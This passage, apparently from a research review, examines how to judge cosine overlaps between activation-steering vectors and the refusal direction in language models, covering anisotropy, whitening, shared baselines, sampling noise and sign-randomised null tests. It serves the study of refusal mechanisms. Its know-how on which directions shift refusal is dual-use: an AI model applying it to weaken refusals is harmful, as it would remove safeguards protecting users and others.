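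Prieto and colleagues found that contributions from other features, which the usual account of superposition treats as noise, can also help. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the network gave them directions with a positive inner product, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a list of months did not produce a false reading. No two months had orthogonal directions, but a purely linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

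How well the network reconstructed some words depended almost entirely on the other words in the input. When "Beatles" was the only word, its R² was near zero. On real text its R² was above 0.5, and the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test samples containing it.

The number of dimensions affects how strongly co-occurrence shows up in the angles between features. At width 200, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker at width 800, but returned with weight decay. A synthetic test varied only the width of a network trained on 12 features, each of which tended to occur with its neighbours in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, where neighbours have a cosine of 0.87 if the spacing is even. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, with a cosine of −1 within each pair. With 12, it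 made them orthogonal.

This makes any overlap with refusal harder to interpret. If apologies often accompany refusals in a model's training text, the model might for that reason alone give the two directions a positive cosine, possibly far above 0.031. That overlap wouldn't show that the apology direction controls refusal. The word networks show that co-occurrence can produce such overlaps, but they are much simpler than a language model, so they don't show how large the effect would be for refusal.

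### What packing leaves open about one pair

The Welch bound limits an average over all pairs, so it only weakly constrains any single pair. In a tight frame of 65,536 directions at width 4,096, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others add up to n/d − 1 = 15. An equiangular frame spreads this total evenly, but the same total also allows a direction to have a cosine of 0.5 with 60 others and zero with the rest. In the extreme case, the frame is 16 copies of the same 4,096 axes. It still reaches the lowest possible RMS cosine, 0.0151, even though every direction has 15 exact duplicates.

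Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,000 independent, equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. When a network was too narrow to represent them all, some features received a direction and others almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The width needed to represent every feature grows as k log(n/k), where k is now the average number of active features. With 10,000 features and 50 active, that is about 265 times an unknown constant.

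The cosine between two features, even when known exactly, may not be the right quantity for predicting interference. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction along which a network writes a feature from the direction along which later components read it. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. If later components read "cat" with (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25), each reading is 1 for its own feature and exactly 0 for the other, so the overlap between the written directions causes no error. However, both readout vectors have length 1.25, so they pick up more noise from elsewhere than unit vectors would.

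For refusal, the relevant number would be the inner product of the steering vector with whatever direction later layers use to read refusal. The difference-in-means vector may not be that direction.

A steering vector can also combine several features. Suppose one combines 25 nearly orthogonal features in equal amounts, including refusal. Its length is about √25 = 5 times that of a single feature, so its cosine with refusal is about 0.2. At width 4,096, this is nearly 13 standard deviations from zero, even if no two of the 25 features overlap more than they would by chance.

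## Why uneven activations raise chance overlap

The 1/√d rule can fail badly for vectors that vary more in some directions than in others. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, notes that real embeddings often have a non-zero mean and uneven variance, which can inflate similarity. Language model activations also have a mean far from zero, and a few directions often carry much of their variance, which is called anisotropy. If two steering vectors both lean towards the same few directions, they overlap more than the isotropic null predicts, even when the behaviours are unrelated.

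### A null model shaped like real activations

Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. We can rotate the space so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated. The new axes are the principal components, and the variances along them, λ₁ to λ_d, are the eigenvalues of S.

Now draw two independent vectors x and y with mean zero and covariance S. Their inner product is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. Each product has mean zero and variance λᵢ², and the products are uncorrelated, so the inner product has variance Σλᵢ², or tr(S²). The squared length of each vector is Σλᵢ on average, or tr S. If we replace the lengths with these typical values, we get

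variance of the cosine ≈ tr(S²) / (tr S)².

This is one over the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, describes as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. If all d variances are equal, PR is d and the old rule returns. If all the variance lies along one axis, PR is 1.

A steering vector for a meaningless behaviour would look like such a draw. If someone splits a set of prompts at random into groups of n₁ and n₂ and subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, the difference has mean zero and covariance (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)S. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the factor (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so using more prompts makes the vector shorter but doesn't make its direction any more uniformly distributed.

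For a worked example, take width 4,096 and let one dimension hold 20% of the variance, with the other 4,095 sharing the rest equally. If the total variance is 1, the sum of squares is

0.2² + 0.8²/4,095 ≈ 0.0402,

so the participation ratio is about 25 and the chance standard deviation is about 0.20. Under the isotropic null it was 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 drops from more than six standard deviations to half of one.

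The formula somewhat overstates the spread when one dimension is this dominant, because a vector with a large value there is also longer than usual. For normally distributed vectors, the actual standard deviation in this example is about 0.16. The cosines also cluster near zero with long tails instead of following a normal curve, so the 5% threshold is no longer 1.96 standard deviations, and a researcher has to find it by simulating draws from S.

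Comparisons with refusal usually involve one fixed direction r̂. If only the other vector is drawn at random, the variance of the cosine is approximately

r̂ᵀS r̂ / tr S,

which is the share of the activations' total variance that lies along r̂. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.45 if r̂ points along the dominant dimension and 0.014 if it has no component there. If just 1% of r̂'s squared length lies along the dominant dimension, a cosine of only 0.1 with that axis, the standard deviation is already 0.047, three times the isotropic value.

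If r̂ were uniformly random, the average share would be exactly 1/d, however uneven S is. Anisotropy therefore raises the average share only when both vectors lean towards the same high-variance directions. The check Luo and colleagues ran with isotropic random directions cannot detect this increase.

### What subtraction removes

A shared mean has a different effect. It moves the centre of the distribution of cosines instead of widening it. If each activation is a common mean μ plus independent noise with covariance S, the typical cosine between two activations is about

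|μ|² / (|μ|² + tr S).

When the mean's squared length equals the total variance, this is 0.5. Averaging makes the bias worse, because it shrinks the noise and leaves μ alone. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) gives the expected cosine between averages of m and n vectors as roughly

1 − (ρ/2)(1/m + 1/n),

where ρ is the noise variance divided by |μ|². With ρ = 1 and 128 vectors in each average, that is 0.992. Two raw average activations would look almost identical whatever the prompts were about.

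Subtracting one average from the other cancels μ. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out that centring the activations first therefore does not change a difference-in-means vector.

Subtracting the mean leaves the variance uneven, as the random split shows. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines isotropy by the covariance matrix alone, but the usual test for it, the average cosine between random pairs, responds mainly to the mean. Earlier work had reported that subtracting the mean made embeddings nearly isotropic, but according to Rudman and colleagues, the measure used there comes out near its maximum for any centred data. Their example is three centred clouds of points in a plane, in which the variance along one axis is 1, 3 or 75 times the variance along the other. The average cosine is zero for all three, but the clouds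 effectively occupy about 2.0, 1.6 and 1.03 dimensions. Their score is the participation ratio (PR) rescaled to run from 0 to 1, (PR − 1)/(d − 1).

### How uneven real activations are

Most of the older measurements are of small models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split each pair's cosine similarity into contributions from the 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for more than 99%. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions. These dimensions also determined which pairs looked similar. Removing one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer left cosines that explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones.

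Much of this anisotropy came from the mean vector. XLNet's dominant coordinate averaged 180 in its final layer, while the others averaged close to zero. In 2024, Godey and colleagues tested whether layers with a longer mean vector also had higher average cosines between representations. They did in most of the language models tested, but not in GPT-2 or two of the speech models, so a nonzero mean doesn't explain all the anisotropy.

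Estimating chance overlap between steering vectors requires the covariance of the activations. Parupudi (2026) measured covariance for sentence embeddings from 19 models in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. GPT-2 had 41% of its variance in one coordinate and used only about two effective dimensions. Among larger base models (those without chat training), the top coordinate held 15% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B. Some embedding models trained for cosine comparison spread their variance far more evenly, with participation ratios above a third of their width.

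Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, recorded the residual streams of ten chat models at the last token of each prompt, at five depths. Participation ratios were only 2.3 to 5.0 on a set of 224 prompts, which asked 14 questions with one-token answers in 16 wordings each. They were 5.9 to 23.4 on 96 story openings. The table uses the story-opening values for Guda's models.

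| Model | Width | Participation ratio | Chance standard deviation, 1/√PR | Isotropic value, 1/√d | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 3,584 | about 7 | 0.38 | 0.017 | Parupudi |
| Mistral-7B, base | 4,096 | about 16 | 0.25 | 0.016 | Parupudi |
| Gemma 27B, chat | 4,608 | 5.9 | 0.41 | 0.015 | Guda |
| Llama 8B, chat | 4,096 | 9.3 | 0.33 | 0.016 | Guda |
| Mixtral 8×7B, chat | 4,096 | 23.4 | 0.21 | 0.016 | Guda |
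| Llama 70B, chat | 8,192 | 10.7 | 0.31 | 0.011 | Guda |
| Qwen 72B, chat | 8,192 | 12.8 | 0.28 | 0.011 | Guda |

Guda found no correlation between the participation ratio and the model's width. Under the isotropic null, a given cosine is more surprising in a wider model. If these measurements are representative, width has almost no effect on how surprising the cosine is once we account for the covariance.

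The chance values in the table are probably too high. Guda removed the component along the output direction of the predicted token, then calculated the participation ratio from only the leading principal components, which lowers it. The formula also overstates the spread when few dimensions dominate, as it did in the worked example. The small number of prompts isn't the main reason for the low ratios, because 96 prompts would still give a participation ratio of about 94 if the activations were perfectly isotropic at width 4,096.

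Other measurements differ on how concentrated chat models' activations are. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts how many principal components it takes to cover a given share of the variance across tens of thousands of English words in running text. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half the variance takes 215 components. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a single component covers 90%, which caps the participation ratio at about 1.2. The Llama count is compatible with a low participation ratio, because one direction with 10% of the variance is enough to keep the ratio below 100, but it suggests a much flatter spectrum than Guda's prompts produced.

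Part of the difference may come from which tokens the researchers included. Some models have massive activations, coordinates whose values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, describe these as occurring only at particular positions or tokens, such as punctuation marks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead reports them at every token in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with larger magnitudes in larger models. If a covariance estimate includes tokens with massive activations but the steering vectors come from tokens without them, the null will be far too lenient.

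It is sensible to estimate S at the same layer and token position as the steering vectors, on similar prompts. The mix of prompts still matters, because a pool that is half harmful and half harmless contains the refusal contrast, which adds variance along r̂. The null would then include part of the effect under study.

### Correcting the cosine

Centring is the simplest correction, but it doesn't change difference-in-means vectors. The other methods act on the covariance, and they all discard or distort some of the information in the activations.

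One option is to remove the dominant directions. In the worked example, deleting one dimension out of 4,096 brings the standard deviation back to 0.016. Parupudi tested this on nine models with concentrated variance, using the rank correlation between cosines and human labels of sentence similarity. The correlation averaged 0.324 before any removal, 0.364 after removing the top principal component and 0.417 after removing the top ten. Removing ten random directions barely changed the gap between cosine and the best alternative measure, so the gain was specific to the dominant directions. On the ten models with more even variance, removing the top ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014, apparently because those components carried information about meaning. It is also hard to decide how many directions to remove, and someone who wants a particular answer can try several cut-offs until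 one gives it.

Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. This works well when the variance is concentrated in individual coordinates, but less well when the dominant direction is spread over many of them, because each coordinate then has only a modest variance.

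Whitening handles both cases. It multiplies every vector by S^(−1/2), which gives the activations the identity matrix as their covariance. The cosine between u and v becomes

uᵀS⁻¹v / √(uᵀS⁻¹u · vᵀS⁻¹v),

and the 1/√d rule applies again to vectors drawn with covariance S. Suppose the variances along two axes are 9 and 1. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. It can also create overlap between vectors that start out orthogonal. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which whitens word embeddings before testing them for social bias, likewise warns that anisotropy can either inflate or compress a genuine association.

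If activations for harmful and harmless prompts both have covariance S around their own averages, and r is the difference between those averages, the best linear classifier scores an activation by its inner product with S⁻¹r. Adding a steering vector v therefore changes the score by vᵀS⁻¹r, which is the whitened inner product of v and r. However, the model's later layers may compute refusal differently from this classifier.

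The main drawback of whitening is that it divides by the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate. The 256 prompts that Arditi and colleagues used to compute candidate refusal vectors give a covariance matrix of rank 255 at most. Since the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, that matrix has no inverse. A researcher has to either collect far more activations or add a constant to the small variances, which makes the cosine depend on that constant.

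Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, base a different weighting on what the directions mean. They call two concepts causally separable if a text can change in one without changing in the other. For example, gender and language are separable because "king" can become "queen" or "roi". Their causal inner product makes separable concepts orthogonal. They estimate it from the vectors that the language model head assigns to vocabulary words. If C is the covariance matrix of these vectors, the inner product of two output directions g and g′ is gᵀC⁻¹g′, which is equivalent to whitening the directions and taking their dot product.

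For vectors added to the final residual stream, the matching inner product is uᵀCv, which uses C instead of its inverse. Adding u raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others, and so does adding v. If we ignore the final rescaling step, the cosine under this inner product (the causal cosine) is the correlation between these two sets of changes over the whole vocabulary. Two vectors with similar effects on the next word therefore have a high causal cosine, even if they are nearly orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

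This approach has two limitations when applied to refusal. C describes the output of the last layer, whereas refusal directions usually come from the middle of the network, where a vector's effect on the next word depends on all the later layers. The approach also assumes we already know which concepts are separable, but we are often trying to find out whether a trait is separable from refusal.

### Noise to remove, or a route between behaviours

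How strictly to correct for high-variance directions depends on how much the model's later layers use them. If those layers make little use of them, a shared component there inflates the cosine similarity between two steering directions without changing refusals. Otherwise, removing the high-variance directions would hide a real way that steering one behaviour affects another.

There is decent evidence that models partly ignore some of the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predictions changed. The dominant coordinates were generally not the ones that changed the predictions most, and their values tracked word position and punctuation.

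In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) found 5 to 10 massive coordinates in each of three Llama-type models and Qwen3 1.7B. Attention and feed-forward blocks kept writing to these coordinates, but the weights that read from the residual stream were unusually small there, especially in the value projection, which determines what information attention carries between tokens. In the layer that read it least, a typical massive coordinate had between 28% and 43% of the average squared weight in the value projection. When they retrained one model with a value projection fixed to read every direction equally, the feed-forward layers did more to suppress the massive coordinates.

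Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this "read-blindness", which is a bit strong. The massive coordinates get a third of the usual squared weight, but their values can be hundreds of times larger than usual, and they remained larger than the others after the normalisation step before each block. Their net contribution may still be considerable.

In other experiments, removing dominant dimensions clearly reduced models' accuracy. Macocco and colleagues studied coordinates in the last layer with extreme values on most inputs, and had each model predict the next word in 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Setting 12 of these coordinates to zero in Llama-8B cut accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%, and setting 38 to zero in Qwen-14B cut it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The outlier dimensions mostly pushed predictions towards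 frequent words such as "the". In Gemma-9B, though, removing them made almost no difference. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) masked the dimensions of Gemma-2-2b-it, a chat model, one at a time while the model answered abstract algebra questions. Most had a negligible effect, but a few caused sharp drops in accuracy. Other extreme dimensions were active on questions in some subjects but not in others.

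Guda's interventions also provide evidence of real structure. Disrupting the directions along which prompts differed most changed the output immediately, and often changed what kind of task the model seemed to be doing. He also found that the output direction of the predicted word was nearly orthogonal to the main axes of variance, at 84 to 87 degrees on average, and interprets this as the model separating its readout from background variation. That interpretation is less convincing, because at width 4,096 a random direction makes an angle of about 86 to 88 degrees with a subspace of 5 to 15 dimensions. Oskin warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to over-interpret in high dimensions without a matched null.

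The evidence doesn't support treating all high-variance directions alike. A coordinate that tracks punctuation is a good candidate for removal, but a direction that separates one kind of task from another is not, because steering along it could plausibly change whether the model refuses a request. None of these experiments measured refusals, so they don't show which kind of direction matters more for refusal.

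The covariance-based null tests only whether an overlap is larger than expected for random directions with the same covariance. An overlap that is no larger can still be harmful. If the refusal direction has a large component along a dominant direction that later layers use, many unrelated steering vectors will shift refusal. To check for this, a researcher could remove the leading principal components from both vectors and measure how much of the cosine similarity remains. If most of it disappears, the researcher could then steer with only the part removed from the steering vector and count how many harmful requests the model answers.

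## Overlap created by the way directions are estimated

The covariance-based null allows for uneven activations but treats the two directions as independent draws. Researchers often subtract activations on the same harmless prompts when computing both directions, use one prompt template for both, or put the desired answer under the same letter. Any of these choices can make two directions overlap even if the behaviours are unrelated. Estimation can also hide overlap, because averaging over a limited number of prompts leaves noise that turns each vector away from its true direction.

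### Two directions with one baseline

Suppose a researcher computes refusal directions for hate speech and for requests beyond the model's abilities, and subtracts the same harmless average both times. Call the two category averages a and b and the harmless average c. The inner product of the two directions is

(a − c) · (b − c) = a·b − a·c − b·c + |c|².

Now treat a, b and c as independent draws around a common centre, with equal spread, and measure them from that centre. The first three terms are then zero on average, which leaves |c|². If the typical squared distance from the centre is s², the inner product averages s² and each direction has an average squared length of 2s². When the draws vary over many dimensions, these quantities stay close to their averages, so the expected cosine is about

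s² / (2s²) = 1/2.

Three such averages form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the directions from c to a and from c to b meet at about 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of about 1/2. The cosines of a triangle's three angles add up to at most 3/2, so with few effective dimensions the expected cosine falls somewhat below 1/2. If the typical squared distance of the harmless average, c, from the centre is q times that of the other two, the cosine is q/(1 + q), which is 0.8 for q = 4 and zero if c is exactly at the centre.

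The derivation applies to both sampling noise and the true positions of the categories, but more data reduces only the noise. If a and b differ from c only because each average comes from a small sample, any real difference will soon outweigh the noise as the sample grows. But the position of c affects both directions however many prompts the researcher collects if the three kinds of prompt really occupy different places.

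Joad and colleagues used a shared baseline for most of their 11 refusal directions. They correctly point out that differences between these directions must then come from the non-compliant prompts, but similarities can come from the baseline itself. Their typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are about what unrelated categories would give. The variation between pairs is more informative, because if two categories are equally far from the benign average, their cosine exceeds 1/2 exactly when they are closer to each other than to that average.

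A component shared by all refusals would produce the same geometry. Adding a vector to both a and b changes the two directions in the same way as subtracting it from c, so the overlap could come from either a common refusal component or a peculiarity of the harmless prompts. Using a second, unrelated harmless set for one of the directions would distinguish these two explanations. The expected cosine for unrelated categories would then be zero unless they shared a refusal component.

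Joad and colleagues also sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether Gemma-2-9B refused them, then compared directions between the resulting groups.

| Directions compared | Average in common | Expected cosine if the groups are unrelated | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refused − harmless answered; harmful refused − harmful answered | Harmful refused | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Harmful refused − harmless answered; harmless refused − harmless answered | Harmless answered | 0.5 | 0.10 |
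| Harmful refused − harmful answered; harmless refused − harmless answered | None | 0 | 0.28 |

A shared baseline doesn't guarantee a large overlap, as the value of 0.10 shows. The pair with no average in common is better evidence of a shared refusal component, because each of its directions contrasts refused with answered prompts while holding harmfulness fixed. Its cosine of 0.28 varied a good deal between resamples (standard deviation 0.13).

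*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) estimates one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear classifier found each direction by contrasting these prompts with the same ten normal prompts. The cosine between the two directions was 0.252, which is 15 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null but only half of what the shared-baseline calculation gives for difference-in-means directions.

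To rule out an artefact of the shared prompts, they trained another classifier to separate the two refusal categories directly. Along its axis, harmful prompts averaged +81.2, questions about the model −78.4 and normal prompts +2.9. This supports their claim that the categories are distinct, but it doesn't show where the remaining overlap comes from, because normal prompts would also fall near the middle if the averages of the three groups formed an equilateral triangle.

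### Templates, datasets and answer letters

Other shared components create overlap in a similar way. Suppose two vectors contain the same component u and are otherwise orthogonal. If u makes up a share f of one vector's squared length and a share g of the other's, their cosine is √(fg). A component that makes up 5% of each vector's squared length gives a cosine of 0.05, above the isotropic threshold of 0.031 at width 4,096.

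Subtracting one side of a contrast from the other mostly cancels the wording they share, but not wording that appears on only one side. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, takes its 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and its 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Both sets have the same system prompt, which should cancel, but any difference in style between the two collections becomes part of the refusal direction.

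The harmless set can contain refusals. Varshney (2026) found in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that a model appeared to refuse 37.5% of Alpaca prompts. Many of these prompts asked the model to work on a passage that the loading code had left out, and the model apologised for not having the passage. After Varshney repaired the prompts, the apparent refusal rate fell to 5%.

There is some evidence that shared templates make learned steering vectors for different concepts more similar. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce a steering vector from a written description of a concept. One version also read the prompt the model was responding to. When they generated 2,500 vectors for ten concepts, vectors for different concepts were noticeably similar in this version, but much less so in the version that saw only the description. They attribute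 the extra similarity to shared templates and linguistic structure, which fits the comparison, but they didn't test this by changing the templates.

Control prompts with the same wording can help test whether a shared template causes the overlap. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used 213 matched sets of four prompts and compared the similarity between the two refusal types with the similarity between their controls. The controls were more similar at every layer, so the refusal prompts showed no extra similarity for a template to explain. This test compared activations, so a researcher would still need to examine the directions after subtraction.

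Vectors built from multiple-choice questions can share a large component that comes from the answer letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering shifted the model's log-likelihood preference by 3.00 towards the target's old letter and by 0.33 away from the target's meaning. The effect of the letter was larger than the effect of meaning in all five reassignments, and a similar letter effect appeared when X, Y and Z replaced A, B and C.

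A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length retained 96.3% of the letter effect. If two unrelated steering vectors each had that much of their squared length along one answer-letter direction, the letters alone would give them a cosine of about 0.15. Putting the desired answer under each letter equally often should largely remove this overlap. On another dataset of social judgements, however, steering followed the answer's meaning more than its letter.

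The wording of the answers can also create overlap. In the sycophancy data of Luo and colleagues, the desired answer always begins with "No" and the undesired answer with "Yes". A refusal direction could plausibly overlap with a vector estimated from this data just because both involve saying no.

Different prompt templates can also make vectors for the same behaviour look unrelated. Braun built vectors for each of 36 behaviours using seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, examples or the answer itself. Cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The prompt types still produced about equally effective vectors on average, and their success across behaviours was often strongly correlated from one type to another. A low cosine between a trait vector and refusal could therefore come from using different prompt templates.

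Reusing source material has a similar effect to reusing a template. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compared emotion directions in a speech model, first using all ten speakers for every emotion and then using different speakers for the two directions in each comparison. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared speakers. With different speakers, two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise had one of 0.60. Anger and surprise therefore overlapped almost as much as two directions for the same emotion, although 0.60 would look moderate on its own.

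### How sampling noise shrinks a cosine

Write v and w for the true directions before scaling, and v + e and w + f for their estimates, where e and f are independent errors with mean zero. The errors don't change the expected inner product, which is still v·w, but they make the estimated vectors longer. The average squared length of v + e is |v|² + E|e|², where E means the average over repeated samples. The measured cosine is therefore about

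cos(v, w) × √(R_v R_w), where R_v = |v|² / (|v|² + E|e|²),

and R_w has the same form. R is the reliability of an estimate. Varshney traces the result to work by Charles Spearman and William Brown on correlations between mental tests in the early twentieth century.

Two independent estimates of the same direction have a true cosine of 1, so their measured cosine is about R. This is why split-half cosines measure reliability. Each half has twice the noise of the full sample, though, which makes the split-half cosine, R½, too low. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the standard correction, named after Spearman and Brown, and averages it over several random splits. Since R½ is |v|²/(|v|² + 2E|e|²), solving for the full-sample reliability gives

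R = 2R½ / (1 + R½).

For example, split-half cosines of 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.95. A true cosine of 0.30 would then appear as about 0.25. Dividing the measured value by √(0.75 × 0.95) reverses the shrinkage, but this correction is unstable when either reliability is low.

Joad and colleagues' data agree well with the formula. Directions estimated from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with a direction estimated from almost 20,000 prompts. The direction from the larger sample has very little noise, so 0.96 should be √R, which makes R about 0.92. In a separate split-half analysis, repeated estimates of the same contrast also had an average cosine of 0.92 with one another. For the contrast between refused and answered harmless prompts, that average was only 0.77. The average cosine between estimates of the two contrasts was 0.10,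 and correcting for noise gives 0.10/√(0.92 × 0.77) = 0.12. Joad and colleagues also got 0.12 when they averaged the repeated estimates before comparing the contrasts.

Reliability depends on how far apart the two groups of activations are compared with their internal variation. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define a signal-to-noise ratio as |v|² divided by the total variance of both groups. With n prompts per group, the formula for R becomes

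R = n × SNR / (1 + n × SNR).

At a ratio of 0.01, 100 prompts give a reliability of only 0.5. In synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. In six real chat models, its correlation with how well the vectors steered was 0.69 to 0.82. Traits that are hard to steer therefore tend to have noisier vectors, which makes their overlap with refusal look smaller than it is.

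The refusal direction is usually well estimated. Varshney measured split-half cosines of 0.978 to 0.994 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts per group. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports bootstrap cosines above 0.9 for refusal in most cases, but 0.7 to 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3-8B after further training. A bootstrap resamples one set of prompts, so its directions share that set's errors. If B is the typical cosine between two bootstrap directions, the reliability is about 2 − 1/B. A cosine of 0.7 to 0.8 would mean a reliability of roughly 0.57 to 0.75.

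The same care applies whenever the samples overlap. Joad and colleagues report a cosine of 0.99 between hate-speech directions estimated from repeated samples, but they drew each sample of 32 prompts from a pool of about 50, so any two samples shared at least 14. Braun compared vectors from subsets of up to 150 prompt pairs with a reference vector that used all 500. For most datasets, the cosine reached 0.95 at 150 pairs. With pure noise it would have been √(150/500), or about 0.55, because the reference includes the subset.

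Shared errors can also raise the cosine between different directions. With a reliability of 0.92, noise accounts for 8% of a direction's squared length, and about half of that noise comes from the harmless prompts. Two directions that use the same 32 harmless prompts would therefore gain about 0.04 in cosine from their common error. Using separate harmless prompts for each direction removes this part of the overlap, but not the part that comes from the true position of the harmless average.

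Some studies use split-half cosines, rather than 1, as the upper reference point. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this when comparing directions for a model's two types of error in assessing patients. Varshney used them to test whether compressing a model's weights to four bits had rotated its refusal direction. The original and compressed models' directions had a cosine of 0.965, while directions estimated from separate halves of the data in the compressed model had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The refusal direction had therefore rotated more than sampling noise would explain.

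### Null directions from the same prompt pairs

Luo and colleagues designed SteerCheck to test whether a steering vector's effect is specific to its direction. They built their sycophancy vector from 128 prompt pairs at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and compared it with three families of 320 null directions. The first family was isotropic, and the second consisted of random directions within the space of the activations' top eight principal components.

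The third family reused the prompt pairs. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i. The steering vector is the average of these differences, d̄, scaled to length one. A sign-randomised direction is

(1/n) Σ εᵢ dᵢ,

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This swaps the positive and negative labels in about half the pairs but keeps the prompts, the template and the method of estimation. The table gives the cosines of the null directions with the real vector.

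| Null family | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | −0.022 to 0.024 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 0.338 | −0.554 to 0.574 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | −0.873 to 0.875 | 25.3% |

The small number of dimensions explains most of the second row. If the real vector lay entirely within the eight-dimensional space, the standard deviation would be 1/√8 = 0.354. The measured value is 0.955 times that, so about 90% of the vector's squared length lies within the space.

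For the sign-randomised family, let u be d̄ scaled to length one, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of each difference along it. The null vector's component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ, whose standard deviation is the RMS of the pᵢ divided by √n. The null vector's length is typically the RMS of the |dᵢ| divided by √n. In the ratio, √n cancels, so the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = RMS(dᵢ·u) / RMS(|dᵢ|).

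Adding prompt pairs shortens the null vectors and shrinks their component along u by the same factor, so it doesn't change that component after the vectors are scaled to length one. For the sycophancy vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577.

A² is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along u. If C is their covariance matrix around the average, then

A² = (uᵀCu + |d̄|²) / (tr C + |d̄|²).

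If every pair has exactly the same difference, C is zero and A is 1, so every non-zero null vector points either in the same direction as the real one or in the opposite direction. Steering is also more reliable when the differences agree more, so sign-randomised directions will tend to resemble the real vector most for the behaviours that are easiest to steer.

Luo and colleagues checked the approximation on 21 combinations of prompts, model and layer, simulating 4,000 sign-randomised directions for each. They used sycophancy data in Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, and data on complying with benign requests in Qwen3-14B, at seven layers each. The simulated standard deviations ranged from 0.440 to 0.921. The approximation, A, had a correlation of 0.979 with them and an average absolute error of 0.075. It is less accurate when the lengths of the differences vary widely. The tests covered only two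 closely related model series, so the size of the effect in other families is unknown.

### What a permutation test can show

A test with sign-randomised directions is a kind of permutation test. Its p-value is valid if, when there is no effect, swapping the labels within a pair does not change the distribution of the results. The p-value can be valid even if many null directions resemble the real vector, but the resemblance limits which alternatives the test can distinguish.

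In SteerCheck, four of the 320 sign-randomised directions had a larger average effect than the real vector. The corrected p-value was 0.0156, above the preset limit of 0.01, so the vector failed this test, although it passed the same test against the other two families of directions. The failure doesn't show that an unrelated direction would work as well, because all four directions had cosines above 0.80 with the real vector.

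A low p-value would also need careful interpretation. The desired answers in these data all begin with "No", so swapping labels changes the first word along with the attitude to the user, and the result could reflect either. Luo and colleagues therefore describe the test as conditional on the labels being interchangeable. In 19 of their 30 checks, they found differences in activations linked to the truth or template of the prompts.

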